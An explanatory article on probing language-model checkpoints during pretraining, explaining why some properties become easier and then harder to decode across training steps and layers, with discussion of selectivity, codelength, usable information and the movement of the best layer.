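# Why properties become easier and then harder to decode during neural network training

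## What a probe measures and how its accuracy can fall

Probing tests what information a neural network's activations contain about its input. A researcher trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of each word in a sentence, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from the activations, the numbers the network computes for that word. If the probe succeeds on words outside its training data, the activations carry information about parts of speech. Most probing studies examine a finished network, but others probe copies saved at successive points in training. When studies do this, they find that the probe's accuracy for some properties rises and then falls, even though the network keeps improving at its own task.

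Most of the networks in this literature are transformer language models. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT Base and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Many image networks process small patches of a picture in a similar way.

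Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which an optimization algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of small steps so that it predicts text better. Most models train on one of two objectives. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to recover hidden or altered tokens from the context on both sides. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2 or the openly available Pythia and OLMo families, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Neither objective includes part-of-speech tags or the other labels that researchers probe for, so whatever a probe finds is a by-product of predicting tokens. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular training steps, and outsiders can probe these to see how the by-product develops.

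### A probing experiment across checkpoints

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger experiments of this kind in *Subspace Chronicles*. They probed five BERT-style models with different random starting weights for nine properties, ranging from parts of speech to sentiment. They probed each model at 58 checkpoints over 2 million training steps, for a total of 2,610 probes. The public checkpoints began at step 20,000, by which time many of the scores had nearly settled, so the team trained its own models to cover the earlier steps.

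The experimenter first loads a checkpoint and freezes its weights. If training the probe changed the network, the result would reflect what the network could learn about nouns and verbs during probing. The experimenter then runs labelled sentences through the network and records the target words' representations at every layer. The sentences are the same for every checkpoint, so differences between checkpoints come from the weights. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the experimenter must choose which one represents the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a survey of 25 models, used the last token.

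Researchers usually train a new probe for each layer. A linear probe multiplies the representation by a matrix of learned weights to get one score per class, then picks the class with the highest score. It can decode a property only to the extent that flat boundaries separate the classes in representation space. Some studies also train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries. Instead of probing each layer separately, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues train a linear probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers. The probe learns the mixture weights, which indicate the depth at which the property is easiest to decode.

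The experimenter tests each probe on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to train it. This data has to be chosen with some care. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses probes to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into the activations of OLMo 3 32B, at seven pretraining checkpoints and in the released base model. Its cross-validation groups the data by passage, so no passage appears in both the training and test data of the same split. The experimenter then plots accuracy against training step, usually with one curve per layer.

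Refitting the probe at every checkpoint matters because representations drift. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the directions that probes for the same property used at successive checkpoints, where 0 degrees means identical and 90 means unrelated. The angle was around 45 degrees during the steepest phase of learning and still 5 to 20 degrees at the end. A frozen probe, which is fitted once and then applied unchanged, can lose accuracy from this drift alone. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes on models in the stages after pretraining and found that their accuracies changed differently.

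The choice of layer can matter just as much. Ravulapalli and Chadha pair several entities with tasks in a prompt, then ask for the task of one of them. Over the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, the gap between accuracy at the best layer and accuracy at the final layer grew steadily to 0.317 (on a scale from 0 to 1). They warn that the gap does not show that information disappears at the final layer. They also discarded one of their older plots because they had chosen the best layer by its test accuracy, which inflates every point on the curve.

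### Accuracy, selectivity and codelength

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It measures only how well a probe of this kind, with this much training data, can predict the property. A high score does not mean that the network learned anything during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues obtained F1 scores above 60% for parts of speech on networks with random weights, at step 0 (F1 is related to accuracy, and here it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones). The probe probably scores this well because even a random network assigns each word a consistent vector, and the probe can memorize which vectors go with which tag.

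Accuracy also has little room to rise once it is near 100%. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed roughly there until the last checkpoint at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to make the probe fail. This amount kept changing after accuracy leveled off, although much of the change turned out to reflect the size of the activations.

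Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure the memorization directly. They build a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task's label set, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. Pretraining gives a network no reason to encode such labels. The probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and storing its label. Selectivity is then the difference

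$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of only 4.5. This large drop in selectivity for almost no gain in accuracy is one reason linear probes remain the default.

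Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer beats its second on part-of-speech accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer is more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probe relies on word identity, which is easier to decode there. Accuracy and selectivity can also move in opposite directions during training. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for a word's lexeme, the base word behind an inflected form ("walk" for "walked"). Accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and tended to decline afterwards, while selectivity was small but rose slowly. Since selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones, accuracy on the random labels must have fallen further. At least part of the decline therefore seems to come from exact word forms becoming harder to tell apart,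 which lowers the accuracy of any probe that works by memorizing them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a real part of knowing a language, and that a plain lookup table solves the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts the property by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Selectivity rests on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps.

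A different remedy is to count the effort of extraction as part of the score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a set of representations with their labels and Bob has the representations only. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe, send him the probe, and then send whatever he still needs in order to recover the labels from its predictions. The codelength is the length of the whole message, the bits for the probe plus the bits for the labels given the probe. In the version that most directly reflects this story it is

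$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is a representation, $y_i$ its label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that a probe with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct label. The second term grows when the probe assigns low probabilities to correct labels. In the first term, $\alpha$ is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution Alice reaches by training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between them is the number of bits needed to describe the trained probe. An elaborate rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one.

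There is also an online version, in which Alice never sends the probe. She first sends a small batch of labels uncompressed. Both parties train the same probe on that batch and use it to compress the next, larger batch, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The code is short when a probe can learn the property from few examples. The two versions gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

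In the bottom layer of ELMo, which holds word vectors without context, accuracy and codelength ranked real and random labels in opposite orders. A probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but the random labels took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 163. Codelength can also detect changes later in training. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' runs, the part-of-speech score had nearly converged within 10,000 steps, while the codelength kept shrinking.

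### Usable information and total information

None of these scores gives the total amount of information that a representation contains about a property. The name for that amount is mutual information. Let $H(T)$, the entropy of the property $T$, be the average uncertainty about its value in bits, and let $H(T \mid R)$ be the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the representation $R$. Then

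$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Only a perfect decoder would reduce the uncertainty about $T$ to $H(T \mid R)$. A real probe leaves more uncertainty, so, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, $H(T)$ minus the probe's average loss in bits is a lower bound on the mutual information between $T$ and $R$. This bound can fall while the mutual information stays constant.

The data-processing inequality is the other piece of theory that matters here. For any function $f$,

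$$I(T; f(R)) \le I(T;R).$$

Processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The representations at a deep layer therefore never contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself, no matter how much better a probe performs on them. A single token's vector can gain information from its neighbours between layers, but the inequality applies to all the vectors of a layer together. The two sides are equal if $f$ never maps two different inputs to the same output, because $f$ is then invertible in principle.

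Transformers appear to be injective, meaning that different inputs produce different representations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT and concluded that its representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in autoregressive transformers, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts produce different representations at the last token, and that any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same representation. It follows that the total information about a property of the prompt, taken at the last token, is constant from step 0 onward and cannot explain a peak in decoding accuracy. However, the theorem assumes smooth activation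 functions and exact arithmetic, and two representations can differ by too little for any practical decoder to distinguish them.

A probe measures usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this like mutual information, except that the decoder must come from a limited family, such as linear classifiers. Their example is an encrypted message that contains everything about the sender's plans, but from which a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information but a great deal of usable information. Training can raise usable information in the same way, and can later lower it.

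A shortage of labelled data also limits the decoder, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) builds that limit into its definition of information. Earlier experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how misleading estimates from limited data can be. They compared BERT with fastText, which in their set-up gives each word the same vector in every context. Anyone who can identify the word from BERT's representation can look up its fastText vector, so by the data-processing inequality BERT's representation must contain at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet the estimate for BERT was no higher than fastText's in six of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to fitting probes on finite data.

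A probe's accuracy can fall between two checkpoints for four reasons. Training may have erased the information, so that no decoder could recover it from that representation. Training may instead have re-encoded the information in a form that the original kind of probe reads less well. The information may have moved to another layer, so that accuracy falls at one layer and rises at another. Or the measurement may have changed, because the experimenter applied a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint to representations that had since drifted, switched layers between checkpoints, or used a score that partly reflects memorized words. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same curve. The proposed causes of the decline also point to different reasons. The information-bottleneck theory, for example, holds that later training discards information about the input, which is a claim about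 erasure. Distinguishing between these reasons takes more than the accuracy of one kind of probe at one layer. It requires testing other decoders or other layers, or changing the network directly.

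## Probe curves that peak and decline during language-model pretraining

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) report an early example of a probe curve that peaks and then falls. They trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for 1 million steps and probed it during training for four properties. Two are grammatical: a word's part of speech and the type of phrase a group of words forms. The other two concern meaning. Coreference resolution means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and semantic role labelling means deciding what part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes, such as who acted and who was affected.

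At layer 8 of 12, the scores for parts of speech and phrase types rose steeply for about 100,000 steps and then fluctuated without improving. The score for semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 steps and declined slightly afterward. In the part-of-speech results, layers near the output first scored lower than layers near the input, then overtook them, and later declined from their best scores. The other three properties followed a similar course at the three layers that Chiang and colleagues plotted for the first 500,000 steps. The score for a property can therefore hold steady at layer 8 but decline in layers closer to the output.

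Chiang and colleagues then ran the same probes on BERT and on ELECTRA, which learns to detect tokens that a smaller network has replaced. Scores again rose quickly and then leveled off or decayed slightly, except in ELECTRA's layers near the output. They call the drop there "highly observable" and suspect that the replacement-detection objective caused it.

These descriptions are also the only statement of how large the declines were, because the paper presents the probe results as curves and gives no table of scores. The main ALBERT curves sometimes fluctuate even after averaging over three neighbouring points, so a slight decline can be hard to distinguish from that fluctuation. Chiang and colleagues trained each architecture only once, so their experiment can't show whether another random start would have produced the same peak. Before publication, they rewrote their probing code and repeated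 the measurements. The exact values changed a little but the trends did not, which makes an accident of probe training less likely but doesn't show whether the trends would recur in another pretraining run.

ALBERT is also unusual in that all its layers share one set of weights. The network applies the same computation 12 times in a row, and it has 12 million parameters where BERT has 110 million. Any adjustment that helps ALBERT's final prediction changes the computation at every depth, whereas training can adjust BERT's last layer without changing the others. A decline at layer 8 could therefore be a side effect of weight sharing. Weight sharing cannot be the whole explanation, since ELECTRA has separate weights for each layer and its decline was more visible, but it is still a reason not to treat the ALBERT curves as typical.

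Whatever ALBERT lost at layer 8 did little harm to its general usefulness. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints (trained all their weights further) on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score was 80.23 for the checkpoint at step 250,000 and 81.50 for the final one.

### Repeated runs of BERT and RoBERTa

In the five BERT-style models that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed, none of the nine properties went into a lasting decline. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then grew more slowly or leveled off. Parts of speech and document topic were within 10% of their final scores by step 10,000, while grammatical dependencies and coreference climbed until about step 100,000. Named-entity recognition (labeling the names of people, places, organizations and so on), sentiment, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence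 follows from another) were still improving after that. Question answering also improved late, but its scores stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so its curve is weak evidence either way.

Some of the overall curves are flat even though particular classes are still improving. Among parts of speech, nouns kept improving after the other classes had settled. Among named entities, people and organizations made large gains late in training, whereas times and numbers stopped improving at around step 10,000. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that the classes that improve late are open-ended. A language has a few dozen pronouns but an unlimited supply of names, so new names keep appearing in the training data.

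Codelength also kept improving, and for more properties than parts of speech. Over a long stretch of training, the F1 scores for coreference, question answering and natural language inference rose little, but their codelengths kept shrinking relative to the untrained network. These properties were still becoming easier to extract, which would not be apparent from the F1 scores alone.

Across the five runs, probe scores differed only slightly between random starts, but the directions the probes used differed almost completely. At the same training step, the subspaces for the same property in two runs were more than 80 degrees apart. The angle was smaller, around 60 degrees, for two networks with the same starting weights but slightly different training text. The starting weights therefore strongly influence how a network encodes parts of speech, but have very little effect on how well a newly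 fitted linear probe can decode them.

This result conflicts with the ALBERT result less than it appears to, because Chiang and colleagues probed one layer at a time, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed a learned mixture of all layers. Suppose that parts of speech become harder to decode at layer 11 but stay decodable at layer 6. A probe on layer 11 loses accuracy, while a probe on the mixture puts more weight on layer 6 and scores as well as before. The most informative depth did shift in these five MultiBERTs runs. A mixture probe's accuracy falls only when no weighting of the layers can make up for the loss, so its steady scores rule out a loss across the whole network but not a decline near the output. Semantic role labelling, the property that declined at ALBERT's layer 8, was not among the nine that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested.

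Two similar studies examined RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training recipe. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) reproduced RoBERTa's pretraining over 1 million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. They trained linear probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech, named entities and grammatical relations between words, again on a learned mixture of layers. On average, 97% of the total improvement in probe performance came within the first 20% of training, and the curves then stayed near their final level.

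Liu and colleagues found falling scores only in tests that involve no trained probe. In these tests the model fills in a blank, and the experimenter checks whether it gives the right word a higher probability than the other options. One test offers "not" and "really" for the gap in "It was ___ hot, it was really cold". Performance rose rapidly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and began to rise again towards the end. Another test offers five options, from "never" to "always", for how often a chicken has horns. RoBERTa scored best on it at initialization and mostly got worse from there. An untrained network has no information about chickens, so its initial score must be an accident of its random weights, and the later fall doesn't show that the network lost something it had learned.

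A model can also gain and then lose the ability to recall individual facts. ALBERT completed "Hamburg airport is named after" correctly at step 200,000, but not at steps 100,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Such tests are weak evidence about decodability because they measure the words a model outputs, which can change even when a probe on the hidden layers decodes the relevant property as accurately as before.

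Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) report a more direct counterexample to the ALBERT curves in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. They trained RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and probed checkpoints over the first 200 passes through the data. Probes for parts of speech, phrase types and grammatical dependencies were near their best performance within 30 to 60 passes, while those for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. So the one property that peaked at ALBERT's layer 8 improved slowly and steadily in RoBERTa.

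The probes may account for part of this difference. Both teams started from the same suite of tests, edge probing, but Chiang and colleagues replaced its small neural networks with linear classifiers and its combination of layers with a single layer. A weaker probe with access to less of the network can show a decline that a stronger one does not. Either way, the RoBERTa result shows that probe performance on semantic roles does not always decline when a masked language model is trained for a long time.

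### Autoregressive models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent of the MultiBERTs study for autoregressive models. It covers Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size using different random seeds. The study applied the mixture probes and codelength measure of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues to seven of the nine properties. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 and rose rapidly until about step 10,000. After that, they were stable for most properties, except in the smaller models.

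Late damage is clearest in the smallest model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia, where changes to the representations late in training could lower the probe scores and lengthen the codes. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on multiple-choice tests also fell in every size except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to a problem called saturation. Earlier work traced saturation to a mismatch in dimensions, in which a small model must predict over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens from representations with only a few hundred dimensions or fewer. When a model's probe scores and test results deteriorate together, the likely cause is a shortage of capacity. This differs from the original puzzle, in which a property becomes harder to decode while the network keeps improving.

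In larger models, several properties become easier to decode throughout the training measured so far. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of probes that separate true from false statements in OLMo-3, using a million labelled examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. It then rose to 0.111 in the released base model, a change too small to interpret from a single run. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released base model.

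Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar trend for entity-task pairings at a fixed middle layer. During pretraining of the Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy rose to between 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.167 for picking at random among the tasks in the prompt. In two smaller Pythia models, it never rose reliably above that baseline. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) describes a third pattern, in which accuracy rose in the first phase of pretraining and fluctuated for the rest. The paper covers 360 checkpoints of one language model and five datasets on subjects such as truthfulness, toxicity and stereotypes.

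The best example of a decline in large autoregressive models comes from Li and Subramani, who found that probes for a word's lexeme, or base word, became less accurate during the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Their checkpoints run from step 5,000 to step 734,000 in OLMo-2 and from step 1 to step 111,000 in Pythia, so both series end a little under four-fifths of the way through the full run. In Pythia, lexeme accuracy was also lower in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones. Inflection, such as singular or plural and present or past, was easy to decode from the same vectors at the earliest checkpoints and became slightly easier, so the decline was specific to the word's identity.

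Meanwhile, selectivity for the lexeme rose because accuracy fell further on the control task's random labels than on the real labels. "Walk" and "walked" have the same label in the real task but separate random labels in the control task. When exact word forms become harder to recognize, a probe can still use what the two forms share to predict the real label, but this doesn't help it predict the random ones.

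Li and Subramani plot the scores across training and tabulate them across the layers of finished models, where the same effect occurs. In GPT-2 XL, lexeme accuracy falls from 0.906 at the first layer to 0.609 at the last, while selectivity rises from 0.092 to 0.135. Subtracting selectivity from lexeme accuracy gives the accuracy on random labels, which falls from 0.814 to 0.474. Selectivity rises because this drop of 0.340 is larger than the drop of 0.297 on the real task.

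The lexeme curve is closer to a decline from a high start than to a rise and fall. The first Pythia checkpoint in this series comes after one training step, when the weights are still almost random. Even a random network gives each word a recognizable vector, so lexeme information did not have to be learned before it could fade. Li and Subramani suggest that models move away from token identity as their representations take in more context, but they also mention a more mundane possibility. There are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and rare words account for most of the errors, so if representations became slightly less distinct in general, lexeme accuracy would fall more than inflection accuracy.

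Evidence from a different method favours the first explanation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, networks that learn a common dictionary of features for several checkpoints, to show when a model uses each feature during training. In Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, features that respond to particular words or word parts were prominent early and faded as features for more abstract grammatical patterns emerged. The shift was sharper in Pythia, and OLMo may have kept more of its surface-level detectors, such as those for suffixes. The method covers only the features with the largest effects and relies on people to interpret them. Still, the results suggest that lexeme scores fall because what the models compute changes, and not just because of a general blurring.

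### Changes hidden by a ceiling

A flat curve is hard to interpret when the scores are close to 100%, as with the moral-content probe that Reblitz-Richardson trained on OLMo-2 1B, which stayed at about 95%. Accuracy at that level would not register a representation that became twice as easy to read, nor one that lost much of its clarity but remained separable. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measures fragility, the amount of noise at which a probe fails. For layer $\ell$, the critical noise is

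$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in \{0.1,\ 0.3,\ 1,\ 3,\ 10\} : A_\ell(\sigma) < 0.6\},$$

where $A_\ell(\sigma)$ is the accuracy of the layer's probe after the experimenter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the activations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. If the probe survives every level, its critical noise counts as 10. A high value means that the two kinds of sentence lie far apart, or that many directions in the representation carry the distinction, so that noise cannot easily drown all of them.

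At step 4,000 the critical noise was 10 at every layer. By step 36,000 the average across layers had fallen to 6.12, with the early layers averaging 1.8 and the late layers still at 10. Taken at face value, these results show that the property's robustness rose and then fell while its probe accuracy stayed the same.

There are several reasons to discount this decline in critical noise. It may partly reflect the size of the activations, which varies between layers and checkpoints, because a fixed amount of noise distorts small activations more than large ones. The scale has only five steps, so a layer can drop from 10 to 3 when its accuracy at one noise level slips from just above 0.6 to just below. The scale also has a maximum, and every layer was at that maximum when the decline began. The 36,000 steps cover about 76 billion tokens, around 3% of the tokens used to train the finished model.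 In OLMo-3 7B, over a much longer stretch of training, the average critical noise rose from 2.68 to 5.14 by step 353,000 and then held at around 5.3. Early layers were again more fragile than late ones, but there was no overall decline.

Reblitz-Richardson obtained a firmer result with harder sentences, in which the moral content depends on a combination of words, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother rather than to humiliate him. Accuracy on these sentences leveled off at around 77%, well below the ceiling. Average critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, a drop larger than the variation across four random train-test splits of the sentences. But the doubt about activation size remains, and all four splits used the same network.

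Another continuous measure is the probe's margin, the distance by which examples clear its decision boundary. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, for 164 elements of the Python language. One probe must distinguish the word "for" at the start of a loop from the same word in a comment or a string. Median accuracy was 0.653 in an untrained network, 0.998 at the first checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens, and 0.999 both at 83.9 billion tokens and at the end. The median margin rose from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 at 83.9 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8 at the end.

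The margin thus grew by about 20% and then fell by about 10%, while accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point. This is one of the few rises and falls in the literature with exact figures, but it rests on three checkpoints of one run, and margins also depend on the scale of the activations. In Wilam's measurements of individual neurons, the response to a Python element shrank in raw units over training for 148 of 169 elements. When Wilam divided each neuron's response by that neuron's usual spread of activity, the response grew for 144 of them, because the spread had also shrunk. A margin in raw units could fall for the same reason, without the property becoming less clear relative to the rest of the representation.

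### The size of the declines and the noise between runs

Random variation alone can make a curve seem to peak and decline. If scores fluctuate around a constant level, the highest will almost always come before the last checkpoint. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. In Reblitz-Richardson's harder moral task, the standard deviation across the four divisions of the data was 0.03 at the end of the series. With that much variation, a final score three or four percentage points below the best would not be evidence of a decline. The larger linguistic datasets have less sampling noise, but Chiang and colleagues' scores still fluctuated on a test set with more than 200,000 labelled words.

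Average scores appear to vary only modestly between training runs. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe the differences between their five seeds as minor. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their 50 runs, defined as runs whose final accuracy on a multiple-choice test was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both had 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training loss. Runs with similar average scores can still give different individual answers. Late in training, the answers of two Pythia models of the same size agreed only moderately after correction for chance. Most work on larger models uses a single run, so experimenters cannot rule out that theirs is unusual.

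By this standard, the decline in lexeme accuracy is the best supported. It occurred in two model families with different developers and training data, the crosscoder results are consistent with it, and the deeper layers of most fully trained models show the same loss of word identity. However, it has not been tested across repeated training runs. The declines near the output of ALBERT and ELECTRA are plausible, though ALBERT's are slight. They come from one run per architecture, and mixture probes on many more runs neither confirm nor contradict them. The evidence on semantic roles conflicts, since probe performance fell slightly at one layer of ALBERT but kept improving in RoBERTa. The late losses in the smallest Pythia models are part of those models' general deterioration.

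Most properties do not decline by the measures in use. In networks of ordinary size, parts of speech, inflection, grammatical dependencies, named entities, coreference, sentiment and the distinction between true and false statements all level off or keep improving. Outside the smallest models, the declines come from probes that read a single layer. The strongest decline is for the identity of the word itself, which the network receives as input and does not have to learn.

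## How the best layer for a property moves and why the last layers specialize

A probe on a single layer cannot show whether the network has lost a property or the property has become easier to decode at another layer. The hypothetical accuracies below illustrate this for a three-layer network.

| Checkpoint | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 75% | 80% | 80% (layer 3) |
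| Middle | 78% | 86% | 88% | 88% (layer 3) |
| Late | 84% | 90% | 79% | 90% (layer 2) |

An experimenter who probes only layer 3 sees accuracy rise from 80% to 88% and then fall to 79%, while one who plots the best score across all layers sees it rise from 80% to 88% and then to 90%. Both curves are correct, but only the second shows whether the property is still easy to decode somewhere in the network.

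### The centre of gravity

Researchers often summarize this kind of movement in a single number, the centre of gravity. It comes from a mixture probe, which learns a weight $\alpha_i$ for each layer $i$. The weights add up to 1, and

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell} \alpha_i \, i,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers and layer 0 holds the word vectors before the network has mixed in any context. Suppose a mixture probe on the invented network gives layers 1, 2 and 3 the weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at the middle checkpoint. The centre of gravity is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.4. If the weights at the late checkpoint are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the centre has moved down to 2.0.

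The centre of gravity is an average, so it doesn't show how the weights are spread across layers. In a 12-layer network, a centre of 6 can mean that all the weight is on layer 6, or that half is on layer 0 and half on layer 12. The weights also don't measure how well each layer would do alone. When neighbouring layers carry the same information, the probe can shift weight between them with almost no effect on its predictions.

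Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked the centre of gravity for their nine properties as the MultiBERTs trained. At step 0, the centre depends on whether the probe does better by memorizing the context-free vectors at layer 0 or by using the random but consistent mixing of words in later layers. Between steps 100 and 1,000, it dropped into the lower half of the network for every property, which suggests that context first becomes useful in the layers nearest the input. It then rose until about step 10,000, while the probe scores were improving fastest.

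After that the properties separated, and their depths did not settle until around step 500,000. Grammatical properties converged towards the middle layers. Document topic moved lower, perhaps because the words in a text often indicate its subject without much context. Sentiment and natural language inference moved higher, as did question answering to a lesser degree. Earlier work on fully trained BERT models had found a similar order, with simple grammar at lower layers and more complex meaning at higher ones. In the MultiBERTs this order emerged late. The depths varied little between the five runs, unlike the directions the probes used.

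Such movement could make one property easier to decode at a given layer while another becomes harder. Between steps 10,000 and 500,000, a probe on a high layer might get worse at decoding topic and better at decoding sentiment, even if the network as a whole encodes both as well as before.

### Movement towards the input in a multilingual model

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) report the clearest case of decoding getting worse at the last layer while improving at lower layers, in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*. They retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer masked language model for 100 languages, and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. For a few languages, they fitted a separate linear probe to each layer for each of two tasks. The first was naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb, and the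 second was natural language inference.

The final layer quickly learned both grammatical relations and inference, but lower layers kept improving and overtook it. On average, the best internal layer beat the final layer by 7.59 percentage points on grammatical relations and by 2.93 points on inference. To measure this shift, Blevins and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its relative performance. This average fell in every language they tested. For grammatical relations it fell by 1.79 layers in Czech, 1.61 in English, 1.08 in Hindi and 2.79 in Japanese. For inference it fell by 2.49 layers in Bulgarian and 2.25 in English, but by only 0.43 in Hindi and 0.77 in Chinese. Probes trained on one language and tested on another showed a similar shift, averaging about one layer for each task. Meanwhile, the model kept getting better at predicting hidden tokens in all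 its training languages.

By the data-processing inequality, any information a probe finds at layer 12 was already present in some form at layer 6. So when Blevins and colleagues describe information as propagating to lower layers, those layers are coming to represent it in a form that a linear probe can decode.

Most of the early climb in the MultiBERTs was probably over before the first XLM-R checkpoint, which could explain why the two studies found movement in different directions. That checkpoint comes after 5,000 steps, each with four times as many examples as a MultiBERTs step. The results for natural language inference are harder to reconcile, since that task moved towards the output in the MultiBERTs and towards the input in XLM-R. The studies use different measures, and an average weighted by performance depends on how the experimenter scales the scores. With raw accuracies as weights,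 the average in the invented example would barely move, from 2.04 to 1.98, because even the worst layer scores 79%. The models also differ. Blevins and colleagues suspect that XLM-R loses some information because it has too little capacity for 100 languages, a problem that BERT does not have. They trained only one model.

### Why the last layer has less reason to keep a property

The usual explanation for a weak last layer starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. To predict a token, a language model compares its last-layer vector $h$ with a learned vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If $y$ is the correct token, the loss is

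$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y^\top h)}{\sum_v \exp(w_v^\top h)}.$$

Some models transform $h$ slightly before this comparison, but the argument is the same. The last-layer vector affects the loss only through the scores $w_v^\top h$. Two vectors that produce the same scores therefore give the same loss, even if a probe could decode a word's part of speech from only one of them.

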